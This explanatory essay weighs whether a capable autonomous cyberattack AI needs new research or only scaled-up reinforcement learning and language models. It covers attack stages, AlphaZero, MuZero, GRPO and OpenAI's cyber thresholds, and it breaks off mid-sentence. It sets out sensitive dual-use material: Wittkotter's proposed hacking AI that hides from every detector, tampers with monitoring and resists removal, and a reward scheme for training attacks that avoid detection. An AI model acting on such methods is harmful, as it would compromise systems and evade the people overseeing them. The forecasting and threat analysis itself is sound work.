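# Whether a capable cyberattack AI needs new research breakthroughs or only known methods at larger scale

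## What the question asks

A cyberattack agent is an AI system that receives a goal, such as obtaining a file from a company's network, and then chooses and carries out the steps of the attack itself. Forecasters disagree about what it takes to build a capable one. Wittkotter argued in 2022 that the simple reinforcement-learning methods of the AI laboratory DeepMind had already put such a system within reach. Others expect it to come from larger language models, and still others think the field lacks a necessary technique that more spending can't make up for.

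The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Two forecasters who agree on all the evidence can still give opposite answers if they define "capable" or "known methods" differently. "Capable" can mean able to break into a neglected office network, or able to get past a bank's security team while it is watching. The meaning of "known methods" depends on the date, since the term covered less in 2022 than it does in 2026.

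### The stages of an attack

Attacks on computer networks follow a similar outline. The attacker first collects information about the target, such as which machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then needs a way in, such as a flaw in a program, a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong attachment. Using a flaw takes an exploit, a piece of code that makes the faulty program do something its makers didn't intend. The first machine the attacker gets into is seldom the valuable one, and the account on it seldom has many permissions. So the attacker tries to obtain higher permissions (privilege escalation), gathers passwords, learns the layout of the network and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) until they can copy data, redirect payments, shut systems down or do whatever else they came to do.

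Security organisations divide the course of a cyberattack in different ways. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, divides it into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. A widely used model from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' behaviour, lists 15 goals, from reconnaissance to the destruction of data.

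The steps of an attack depend on each other. An agent that is good at finding flaws but can't move through a network gets no further than the first machine. The chain can also be long. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the takeover would take a human about 20 hours.

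An attacker must avoid detection throughout all of these steps. NCSC describes intruders who, once they control an administrator's account, take great care not to set off the system's monitoring and may temporarily disable it. MITRE has two entries for concealment, one for blending in with normal behaviour and one for breaking defenders' monitoring tools.

The steps also differ greatly in difficulty. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort and knowledge. They used detailed records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each phase had been, relative to the others, in past cases. They write that three kinds of work had long limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups: searching for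 vulnerabilities, developing exploits, and sophisticated social engineering, or deceiving people into granting access. Discovering one zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can take months of expert research.

### What ordinary tools had already automated

Software automated much of an attacker's routine work long before AI agents existed. NCSC divided attackers' tools and techniques into bespoke ones and commodity ones, which are available to anyone on the internet and relatively simple to use. Security specialists develop many commodity tools to test their clients' systems. These tools can scan networks for machines with publicly known flaws and run ready-made exploits against them. The Metasploit Framework, an open-source program for writing and running exploits, has existed since 2003. Other software sends millions of deceptive emails, or maps a network from the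 inside once an intruder has gained access.

Some older programs even carried out a whole attack without a human operator. A worm, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, breaks into a machine, copies itself there and starts looking for the next one. But its author has fixed every step in advance, so it has no alternative method when a machine lacks the expected flaw. Products sold as "automated penetration testing" range from scripts of this kind to experimental planners, and they remain weaker than human experts at finding deep or unusual flaws.

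Humans still did the bespoke work of finding unreported flaws, turning them into reliable exploits, making sense of unfamiliar networks, and deciding what to do when a plan failed. NCSC reported in 2016 that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, which gives some idea of how scarce that skill was. It also observed that bespoke methods usually become commodity ones after someone discovers their use, sometimes within days. A cyberattack agent would do the bespoke work itself, so a fair test has to include something that a scanner and a library of old exploits could not do.

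### Reinforcement learning, language models and agents

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program observes a situation, takes an action and sometimes receives a numerical reward; the training procedure then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The procedure searches for a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A reward is verifiable when an automatic check can give it, for instance by confirming that a program passed its tests or that the attacker has read the target file. A reward is sparse when it arrives only at the end of a long series of correct steps. Rewards in hacking are both verifiable and sparse. A computer can easily check success, which suits reinforcement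 learning, but success may take dozens of steps, and a program that never succeeds early in training gets no reward to learn from.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, including program code and much of the published writing on computer security. This gives the model knowledge that a reinforcement learner starting from scratch would have to discover by chance. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. The computation a trained model uses on a task is called test-time compute. It is usually counted in tokens, and a user can increase it without retraining the model.

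An agent is a model that acts in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a command, software called the harness runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next command. The harness also supplies tools, records what the agent has tried, and may divide the work among several copies of the model. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to the whole loop. Capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises in which the solver must recover a hidden string, suit this training because the string gives a clear test of success. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which people practise attack and defence, offer longer exercises of the same kind.

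### Three bars for "capable"

A claim that a capable cyberattack agent exists, or soon will, needs a target attached to it. Three bars cover most of what forecasters have in mind:

1. Weak targets. The agent compromises weakly defended systems: networks with missing updates or careless settings, or practice networks with planted flaws, where nobody is watching.

2. Hardened targets. The agent compromises systems that have up-to-date security controls and no deliberately planted weakness, and no human helps it along the way.

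3. Active defenders. The agent does this while people or defensive systems watch the network and respond, and they fail to stop it before it reaches its goal.

AISI made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It judged the model able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had been given network access, but declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test ranges had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. Success under those conditions counts as a slightly easier version of Bar 1, because the model did not have to gain access to the network itself.

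Bar 3 differs from Bar 2 in the kind of difficulty as well as the amount. An agent attacking an unwatched system, however well built, can fail a hundred times and lose only the cost of the computation. If the system is watched, any of those failures may alert someone who then disconnects the machine or changes the passwords. The boundary is blurred in practice because modern hardened systems usually include some automatic detection. The dividing question is whether anyone or anything responds during the attack. An attacker with thousands of possible victims can profit from an agent that succeeds one time in ten, but an attacker with a single alert target may get only one attempt.

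Among the definitions that AI companies use for their own models, OpenAI's is the most useful to set beside these bars, because the company has declared one of its models to have met it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- The exploit condition: the model, equipped with tools and working without human help, can discover zero-days of every degree of severity and write working exploits for them. It must manage this in many critical systems that are hardened and in real use.

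- The whole-attack condition: the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it only a broad goal.

Both conditions correspond to Bar 2, but neither matches it exactly. The exploit condition involves the same kind of target but covers only part of an attack, so a model could meet it and still be unable to navigate a large network. It is also broader than Bar 2 because it requires "many" hardened systems, and one or two would not be enough. The whole-attack condition covers an entire attack, as Bar 2 does, but also requires novelty, so an agent that beat hardened targets with known techniques might meet Bar 2 but not the condition. Neither condition mentions active defenders, and nothing in the Critical definition corresponds to Bar 3.

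The High level falls lower, somewhere between Bar 1 and Bar 2, because a model can reach it by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI later explained that High includes meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. This brings in stealth, but helping a human intruder is a weaker requirement than evading defenders without human help.

A model can be rated Critical for meeting either condition, so the rating alone doesn't show which one it met. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rated the company's earlier models High and said it could no longer rule out Critical for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave Astra the Critical rating on September 1. The evidence it described was mainly exploits, including some against a hardened browser and operating system, and it bears much more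 directly on the exploit condition than on the whole-attack condition. The definition of Critical may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August, now that its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly drafted in 2023.

### Scaling, engineering and breakthrough

"It needs no breakthrough" and "scaling is enough" are different claims if engineering is counted separately from research and scaling, though people often use them interchangeably. A capable cyberattack AI might need no new research breakthrough but still need engineering work in addition to scale.

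Scaling means using the same technique with more compute, data or training tasks, or with a larger model. If scaling is enough, a laboratory that repeats its last training run with ten times the budget will get a model that is better at cyberattacks. Letting an existing model work for longer would also improve its results, because scaling includes compute used at test time.

Engineering means building software around an existing model without changing the model's parameters. A team might give the agent better tools for inspecting programs, a more reliable memory of what it has tried, or a second model that checks the first one's plans. If engineering is enough, the model already has the raw ability, and the harness limits its performance.

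A research breakthrough is a new technique without which nobody could reach the capability at any affordable scale. Halving the cost of training is an ordinary improvement. A method counts as a breakthrough if it lowers the cost of a capability from more than any company or state could pay to an amount some of them can, even if the old method would eventually have worked with unlimited money.

Scaling and engineering both count as known methods. Most real progress mixes them, and the boundary between them is unclear. For example, building a thousand realistic practice networks takes a lot of engineering labour, but the networks are training tasks, so using them with an unchanged technique counts as scaling. OpenAI's exploit condition allows for engineering because it includes whatever the model can do with tools.

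The distinction matters most when interpreting results. If larger training runs stopped producing better attackers, that would count against scaling, but it would not show that a breakthrough is necessary, because a better harness might still close the gap. If a new harness doubled a model's success rate on the same tasks, that would show that earlier tests had understated the model's ability and that it was a mistake to read its low scores as a sign of a missing technique. The case for needing a breakthrough is strongest when the same failure remains after serious trials of both larger budgets and better harnesses.

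Whether a method counts as "known" depends on the date chosen, and that date can decide the answer by itself. One example is training a language model to reason at length by reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards for solving mathematics or programming problems correctly. The component techniques were all public in 2022. Researchers had trained language models by reinforcement learning, and some had rewarded code-writing models when their programs passed tests. But nobody had published evidence that doing this on a large scale produces a model that plans, notices its errors and changes course over thousands of tokens. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its method in January 2025. By April 2025, OpenAI was writing that "reasoning advances" could unlock new abilities with less training than "the previous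 paradigm" had needed.

If a laboratory uses this recipe in 2026 to build an agent that clears Bar 2, a forecaster who said in 2026 that known methods would suffice is right. The agent doesn't settle whether a forecaster who said the same in 2022 was right, because the full recipe was not known then, but the methods of 2022 might have produced such an agent at a higher but still affordable cost. The 2026 success supports the 2022 forecast only if one can show that the techniques added in between were helpful but not necessary.

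### Why the answer matters to forecasters

Each answer implies a different way of estimating when such agents will arrive. If scaling is enough, a forecaster can extend the trends in spending, hardware and measured performance to get a rough date. If engineering is enough, the necessary model may already be in use without anyone realizing it, with only the software around it missing. If a breakthrough is required, it could come next month or in twenty years, and steady progress on existing tests does little to narrow the range. The estimate also depends on how capable the agent must be, since methods that are enough for weak targets may fail against active defenders.

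The answer also affects how many actors can build an agent. Scaling favours the few companies and states that can pay for the largest training runs, at least until the cost of a given level of performance falls. Engineering is open to any skilled team with access to a strong model. If that model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify it, its developer cannot revoke that access. A breakthrough would start with whoever found it, and its spread would depend on secrecy and on how much compute it required.

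In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects the most advanced cyber capability to spread beyond a handful of American laboratories before long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage before offensive capability becomes widely available. Both documents argue for policies that OpenAI wants governments to adopt, and their predictions are judgments that don't rest on a measured rate of spread. The predictions fit better if engineering around downloadable models is sufficient, since the window would then be short. It would be much longer if each new attacker had to finance a frontier training run.

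Rodriguez and colleagues describe the same concern in terms of cost. They think the main danger of advanced AI is that it could make the stages of an attack that used to require scarce experts much cheaper, so that attacks once limited to well-funded groups come within reach of others. By their argument, an agent can do serious harm even if it uses no technique beyond a skilled human's ability, provided that it works cheaply and for many people at once.

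## The view that simple reinforcement learning is enough

This view starts from programs DeepMind built in the late 2010s, which reached superhuman play in board games using only the rules, a way to tell who had won, and a great deal of computation. Wittkotter claimed in 2022 that a motivated organisation could turn hacking into the same kind of problem. Judging that claim requires knowing fairly precisely how the programs learn and what their designers had to give them.

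### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s). The list p gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess about what to play. The number v, between −1 and 1, estimates how the game will end. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

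Before each move, the search explores possible continuations. In training it ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and goes down the tree of moves, always taking the move a with the highest score:

Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that move a has led to, and P(a) is the network's probability for a. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, N is the total number of tries from that position, and C sets the balance between the two terms. A move's second term shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search concentrates on promising moves but still occasionally checks neglected ones. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it and the search passes the value back up the path. After the simulations, each move's share of the tries gives new probabilities,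 π. These are usually better than p because they take account of what happens next.

The program plays both sides of a game in this way until it ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pushes v towards the actual result. The second pushes p towards π, so the network learns to guess at once what the search had to work out. The improved network plays the next games, its searches are better in turn, and the cycle repeats.

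AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and in a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network steered the search towards promising moves. The training time slightly understates the computing involved, since 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were producing the practice games.

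AlphaZero also had perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to work out which position follows from a move, to recognise the end of a game and to score the result. Its search is possible only because the program can try a move in a perfect simulator, examine the consequences and take the move back.

Self-play also provided an opponent of the right strength. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins unless they draw, so the earliest games give some information about which moves are better. An AI learning to attack computer systems doesn't have this advantage, because the systems don't adjust their difficulty to its skill.

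*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design can be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same algorithm for each game but trained a separate copy for each, and the chess copy can't play Go. A hacking program built the same way might need fresh training for every new kind of system, which would be a serious handicap for an agent that has to cross a network of different machines.

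### MuZero

An attacker in an unfamiliar network has no set of rules from which to compute the result of each action. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, partly removed this obstacle by learning its own model to use in place of given rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns the program's observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third, like AlphaZero's network, returns move probabilities and a value. The search runs entirely inside this learned model. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves correctly over five imagined steps, so its internal states don't have to resemble the real ones, and it can ignore anything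 on the screen that doesn't help with those predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best method in 42 of them. These results are the best technical support for Wittkotter's view because they show that a program can plan well without being told how its environment works. The MuZero paper suggests that such methods might extend to real problems that have no perfect simulator.

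The same paper points to several problems with applying the method to hacking. The most obvious is how much practice it needs. Even the version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or more than 900 hours of play. MuZero was not given the rules, but it had unlimited access to the real game and could lose any number of times.

Game-playing agents also chose from a small, fixed set of actions. An Atari controller allows 18 actions and AlphaZero's encoding of chess allows 4,672, while an attacker at a command line can type any text.

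Schrittwieser and colleagues also note that their method doesn't directly address games of imperfect information, such as poker, in which players can't see everything that matters. Attackers are always in that position, since they don't know what software runs on the next machine or whether anyone is watching.

Extra planning with a learned model also soon stops helping if the model is somewhat inaccurate. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had far more time to search than it had used in training. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and the paper suggests this was because the learned model was less accurate there.

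Hacking from scratch resembles Go less than it resembles the games in which MuZero learned nothing useful. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, MuZero scored 0 and a human tester scored 4,753. In *Pitfall!*, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester about 6,464.

### The "Reward is enough" hypothesis

Wittkotter named a more ambitious paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), as his inspiration. It proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve a single purpose, maximising reward. On this account, nobody needs to build perception, language, social intelligence or generalisation separately, because an agent in a rich environment will acquire them as they help it collect more reward. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn to recognise dirt, handle crockery and perhaps understand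 the people who make the mess.

The 2021 hypothesis goes beyond an older idea with a similar name, and course slides from McGill University (2022) compare the two. The older "reward hypothesis", associated with Richard Sutton, a co-author of the 2021 paper, holds that any goal can be described as maximising a single number. The 2021 hypothesis concerns what an agent will become able to do if it pursues such a number. Other slides from McGill, where another co-author, Doina Precup, teaches, call the paper a thought experiment.

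The hypothesis gives little indication of how much training an agent would need. Its central claim, which Alexander quotes at length in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, is that abilities an environment repeatedly demands "must ultimately be produced in the agent's behaviour", provided the agent can keep improving its reward. "Ultimately" could mean a week on a large cluster or longer than anyone could pay for. The paper also refers to a "sufficiently powerful" learning agent without identifying an existing algorithm that qualifies. Someone could therefore have accepted the hypothesis in 2022 and still believed that a capable cyberattack agent needed a research breakthrough.

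In his reply, Alexander distinguishes what reinforcement learning can achieve in principle from whether humans can design good enough reinforcement learners. If they can't, he writes, reinforcement learning may be a possible route to general intelligence but not a practical one. He adds that successes at individual tasks can't show that the method is enough for general intelligence, because there may always be some other ability it fails to produce. The first point applies fully to hacking, but the second matters less because hacking is a narrower target than general intelligence.

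Herbert Roitblat's harsher reply, *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that the paper repeated its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is fair of the hypothesis as a forecast, but less so of the evidence from AlphaZero and MuZero, which is specific, though limited to games.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes that one number can express everything an agent should care about, and argues for rewards with several separate components. The paper is about general intelligence and its safety, but the same problem arises in a cyberattack. An intruder wants to reach the data, stay unnoticed and avoid crashing anything, and these aims conflict.

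Suppose an agent receives 1 for reaching its goal and loses λ if someone detects it. If an attempt succeeds with probability q and is detected with probability d, its expected reward is q − λd, while doing nothing earns 0. Early in training q is close to zero and d isn't, so almost any penalty teaches the agent to do nothing. If λ is tiny, the agent learns attacks that are easy to detect. A designer can work around this, for example by adding the penalty only after the agent has learned to succeed. A single-number reward therefore remains possible, but somebody has to design it with care, which makes "simple" seem like the wrong description of the method.

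### Wittkotter's argument

Erland Wittkotter is a physicist, inventor and founder of a company called ASI-Safety-Lab. His post *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* (2022) described a system with four abilities: it would find or create flaws that let it get round access controls, steal passwords and encryption keys without leaving traces, hide from every method of detection, and make itself impossible to remove. He didn't think this required artificial general intelligence, and he expected skilled people to build it as a tool for hacking faster and with less labour.

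A follow-up post the same year divided the idea into two types. Type I stays on the attackers' own machines, where it analyses software and produces exploits. Type II runs on the victims' computers, hides and resists removal. The difference matters a good deal for the forecast because Type I resembles the exploit condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, while Type II goes well beyond Bar 3. Type II has to defeat nearly all defenders at once and keep defeating them.

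He began by arguing that rewards in hacking are verifiable because a yes-or-no test can check for success, and he was largely right about finding flaws. A model may take a long time to pass such a test for the first time, but the test takes few resources to run and its result is hard to dispute.

Wittkotter next claimed that reverse engineering is a finite game. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does and where it is weak without its source code. He conceded that this is neither quick nor easy, but thought that because the goal is known, one could define rules and train an AI to play. The AI would guess what each part of a program does, rank the guesses by how likely they are to matter, and test the best ones. The ranking corresponds to AlphaZero's p, and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the attacker controls, corresponds to the rules. He summarised "Reward is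 enough" as the idea that "a problem is turned into rules for a game". That describes AlphaZero better than it describes the hypothesis, which includes nothing about turning problems into games.

He then pointed out that defenders must find and repair every flaw without introducing new ones, while an attacker needs to find only one. An AI can therefore fail on nearly every program it examines and still be useful to an attacker. But exploiting a flaw is usually only one step in an attack. In the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the intruders got in through a single flaw in a public web portal. They then moved through the network, collected usernames and passwords, and took four months to extract the records of 147 million people.

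Finally, he found it frightening that the code that makes AI work is relatively simple, and wondered whether skilled individuals might one day build a Hacker-AI at home in a few weeks. He is right about the code, since MuZero's equations fit on one page. The expensive parts are the processors that generate experience and the environment that supplies it. Chess came with a ready-made environment, but someone would have to build one for hacking, with thousands of varied targets and a reliable way to check success on each.

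In that 2022 follow-up, Wittkotter hoped it would take "one, two, or even five years" (2023 to 2027) for tools and methods to become widely available to hackers who wanted their own version. He gave no calculation for these figures. He thought secret work had probably begun seven or eight years earlier and that governments likely already had Type I. His posts report no experiment, and he described his reverse engineering experience as limited.

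Some of his claims are impossible to check because nobody could observe a perfectly hidden Type II. Type I is easier to test. He suggested that if criminals had Type I, the price of zero-days would fall because flaws would no longer be scarce.

### What Schneier claimed

The security technologist Bruce Schneier also gives limited support to the view that AI hacking needs no breakthrough. His essay *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) says that "most" AI hacks don't need major research breakthroughs, but the longer report it summarises, the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), says only that "some" don't.

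In both texts, "hack" covers any clever use of a system that its designers didn't intend. Schneier's examples include tax loopholes, financial regulations and the manipulation of people by chatbots, so a claim about most hacks in this sense is weak evidence about breaking into hardened networks. Schneier was more cautious about cyberattacks in the report, where he expected fully autonomous attack capabilities to be years away. He guessed that AI systems would routinely beat human teams at capture-the-flag contests in less than a decade, even though the winner of DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automatic hacking programs, had come last against humans that year.

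Schneier also said that a learning system needs rules that a computer can process, a defined goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. Go provides all three precisely. Most human systems are ambiguous, and he thought this would protect them for a while. Software falls somewhere in between, because a processor follows its instructions without ambiguity, but the behaviour of an organisation's network depends on employees, suppliers and improvised fixes that no specification records.

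His remarks supported both sides of the larger question. He attributed most of the improvement in computer Go to greater computing power and a smaller part to scientific advances. But he also warned that progress in AI is discontinuous and that nobody knows what will prove easy "until the breakthrough occurs".

### Objections and answers

One objection is that there are too many possibilities to search. Wittkotter raised this problem himself, against Schneier's hope that AI might one day help defenders remove every flaw before release. He argued that complexity makes the search space extremely large, and he asked whether hacking was a finite game or an infinite one. A search space too large for defenders should also be a problem for attackers, but he answered that attackers need to search only a small part of it and that an AI can discard whatever looks unpromising.

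A finite problem can still be far too large to search exhaustively. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. But a learning program can do well without seeing most of the possible states. *Learning to Play* puts the number of positions in chess at 10⁴⁷ and in shogi at 10⁷¹. If AlphaZero's 44 million chess games lasted 100 moves each, with 800 simulations per move, the program examined fewer than 10¹³ positions. It played superbly after seeing this tiny fraction of the game because positions resemble one another, so what it learned from one applied to others.

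So the objection fails if it rests on counting alone. Success depends on whether software flaws have enough in common for a program to learn where to look, and whether the program gets signals that it is getting closer to one. Human experts learn to spot suspicious code, which suggests that there are patterns to learn. But they also draw on years of knowledge about programs and programmers, which an AlphaZero-style learner starts without.

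Another objection is that real systems aren't games. A game developer commenting under Schneier's essay reported that AI is very good at finding holes in the rules of games, but called it "sleight-of-hand" to conclude that the same would work in the real world. Wittkotter's scheme partly answers this. An attacker can obtain a copy of commercial software and run it in a virtual machine, which simulates the target as faithfully as AlphaZero's chessboard simulated chess. The agent can make all its mistakes there. He expected a mature system to practice in private and attack the real target only once, with an attack certain to succeed.

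That would partly meet Bar 3, since defenders can't respond to attempts they never see. But it works only for the parts of a target that an attacker can copy. Nobody can download a particular bank's network, with its own settings, passwords and security team. The agent would need a learned model of those parts, like MuZero's, and would have to train it by interacting with the real system, where failures attract attention.

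The claim that the AI could stay hidden drew the most direct criticism. A commenter under the first post told Wittkotter that he was "massively overestimating" the ability of even a very strong hacking AI to hide from everyone. The commenter argued that the AI would have to evade all of the world's many kinds of devices and detection systems, or stop the news from spreading when one of them caught it. The commenter added that military networks are harder targets and that a state whose attack was discovered could expect retaliation.

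Wittkotter answered that there are thousands of different detection set-ups, perhaps ten thousand, not millions. Operating systems share the same basic design, so methods of concealment should carry over between them. A system that can alter software can also alter the detection software, and operators mostly believe what their tools report. He admitted that he knew too little about military systems, and said only that he distrusted claims about how well protected they were.

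These answers assume much of what Wittkotter needed to show. An agent can tamper with a machine's monitoring only after taking control of that machine unnoticed, and that doesn't give it control of a separate device recording the network's traffic. The training signal is also a problem. An intruder in a real network can easily verify that it has reached a file, but not that nobody has noticed, because competent defenders don't announce what they have detected. Wittkotter proposed to train concealment in war games against detection tools, which would produce an agent good at evading those particular tools. The commenter agreed that such a weapon could be built and compared it to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The two disagreed over whether it could escape discovery everywhere, so their exchange has little bearing on Bars 1 and 2.

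### From board games to code and proofs

DeepMind later applied the AlphaZero method outside games. The closest case to machine code is AlphaDev, announced in 2023, which treated writing a short program as a single-player game. The state was the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory, and each move added one low-level instruction. The reward depended on whether the program gave correct outputs on test inputs and on how fast it ran. AlphaDev found faster routines for sorting very short lists, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them.

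AlphaDev supports Wittkotter's view. A year after he wrote, this close relative of the 2017 algorithm was producing machine-level code that improved on the work of human specialists. But its task was far easier than a hacker's. It wrote tiny sorting programs, using 17 instructions instead of 18 to sort three items and 42 instead of 46 to sort five. Anyone can state exactly what a correct sorting program does, and test every candidate in an instant. Reverse engineering starts from enormous programs with no specification. Schneier's Belfer Center report gives the length of Windows 10 as about 50 million lines, all written by other people for purposes that the attacker has to infer.

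AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a pre-trained language model that proposes proof steps with an AlphaZero-style search and training loop that improves the model. It proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The reward is verifiable and sparse, as in hacking, because a proof either passes the check or doesn't, and one wrong step makes it fail. A second language model, a version of Google's Gemini, translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on.

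AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, which brought the combined score to silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours in total.

AlphaProof shows that search and reinforcement learning can cope with sparse rewards, which MuZero could not handle in some Atari games, and with a practically unlimited choice of moves, which none of MuZero's games had. But it had the help of a language model already trained on a large amount of human writing, and a huge supply of problems of graded difficulty. Random moves in Lean would almost never produce an interesting proof. AlphaProof is good evidence that reinforcement learning is a useful ingredient, but it gives little reason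 to think that reward would have been enough without the language model.

### "The Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton restated the general position in their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience". They argued that AI trained on human data was approaching a limit, because the most useful data was running out and because imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They expected the next advances to come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience, which would come in long, continuous streams instead of short conversations. These agents would act directly on their environment, receive rewards based on measurable results instead of human ratings, and plan using models of what their actions would do.

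AlphaProof was one of their main examples. They reported that it began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. They also pointed to new agents that operate a computer through the same interface a person uses. Their essay isn't about cyberattacks, but a computer that an agent can operate freely, with automatic checks on the outcome, is the sort of environment they had in mind.

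The essay also complicates the claim that the methods of 2022 were sufficient, because Silver and Sutton, the most prominent advocates of learning from reward, were still asking for new research in 2025. They complained that work on language models had bypassed several core parts of reinforcement learning. Human raters had replaced learned estimates of long-term value, knowledge from human text had reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms had made models of the environment seem unnecessary. Silver and Sutton wanted researchers to return to these problems and find better methods for agents that learn over long periods, though they expected much of this work to build on ideas the field already had.

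## The view that scaling language models is enough

Supporters of scaling defend the shortcut that Silver and Sutton criticised. They expect an ordinary language model, trained on more text and more checkable tasks, to become a capable attacker using only the methods known in 2026. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attack skill is mostly reading code, using tools and persisting.

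2. General training improves all three.

3. A computer can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded.

4. So more of the same training yields attack skill, whether or not anyone aims at it.

The claim that nobody has to train for attack skill deliberately depends on the first two premises. A company that trains a model to repair unfamiliar software is teaching it to follow other people's code, run commands, interpret error messages and try again. If premise 1 is right, those are most of the skills an attacker needs. Under premise 3, such training works well because programming tasks come with tests that a computer can run. The same premise implies that a company that wants attack skill can train for it directly.

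The argument also requires the improvement to continue far enough at a price somebody can pay, a premise its supporters seldom state. Without it, the conclusion is only that models will get better at attacking, and they could still fail to breach hardened targets.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining narrows the unlimited set of commands an attacker could try. A model that has learned to predict text about computers assigns high probability to commands a knowledgeable person might try next and negligible probability to gibberish.

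Small differences in these probabilities matter a lot over a long task. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps in a row, with no chance to recover from a mistake, and the model chooses each step correctly with probability p. Its chance of finishing is p¹⁰. A program typing random characters would have a p near zero and almost never finish. A model with p = 0.5 succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, at 0.8 about once in nine, and at 0.9 about once in three.

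Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting software flaws professionally, emphasizes this head start in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). He points out that a leading model has already learned the documented types of flaw and how large programs fit together before anyone gives it a task. Willison (2026), in a note with the same title, summarizes Ptacek's explanation of the agents' success as "baked-in knowledge, pattern matching ability and brute force".

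### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The next stage of training makes the model's good guesses more frequent. A common procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task G times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. The procedure then compares each reward with those of the whole group:

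Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. Aᵢ is called the advantage, and it is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to read a protected file on a practice machine, and a checker gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two attempts succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from what the model did in the failures to what it did in the successes.

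Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase

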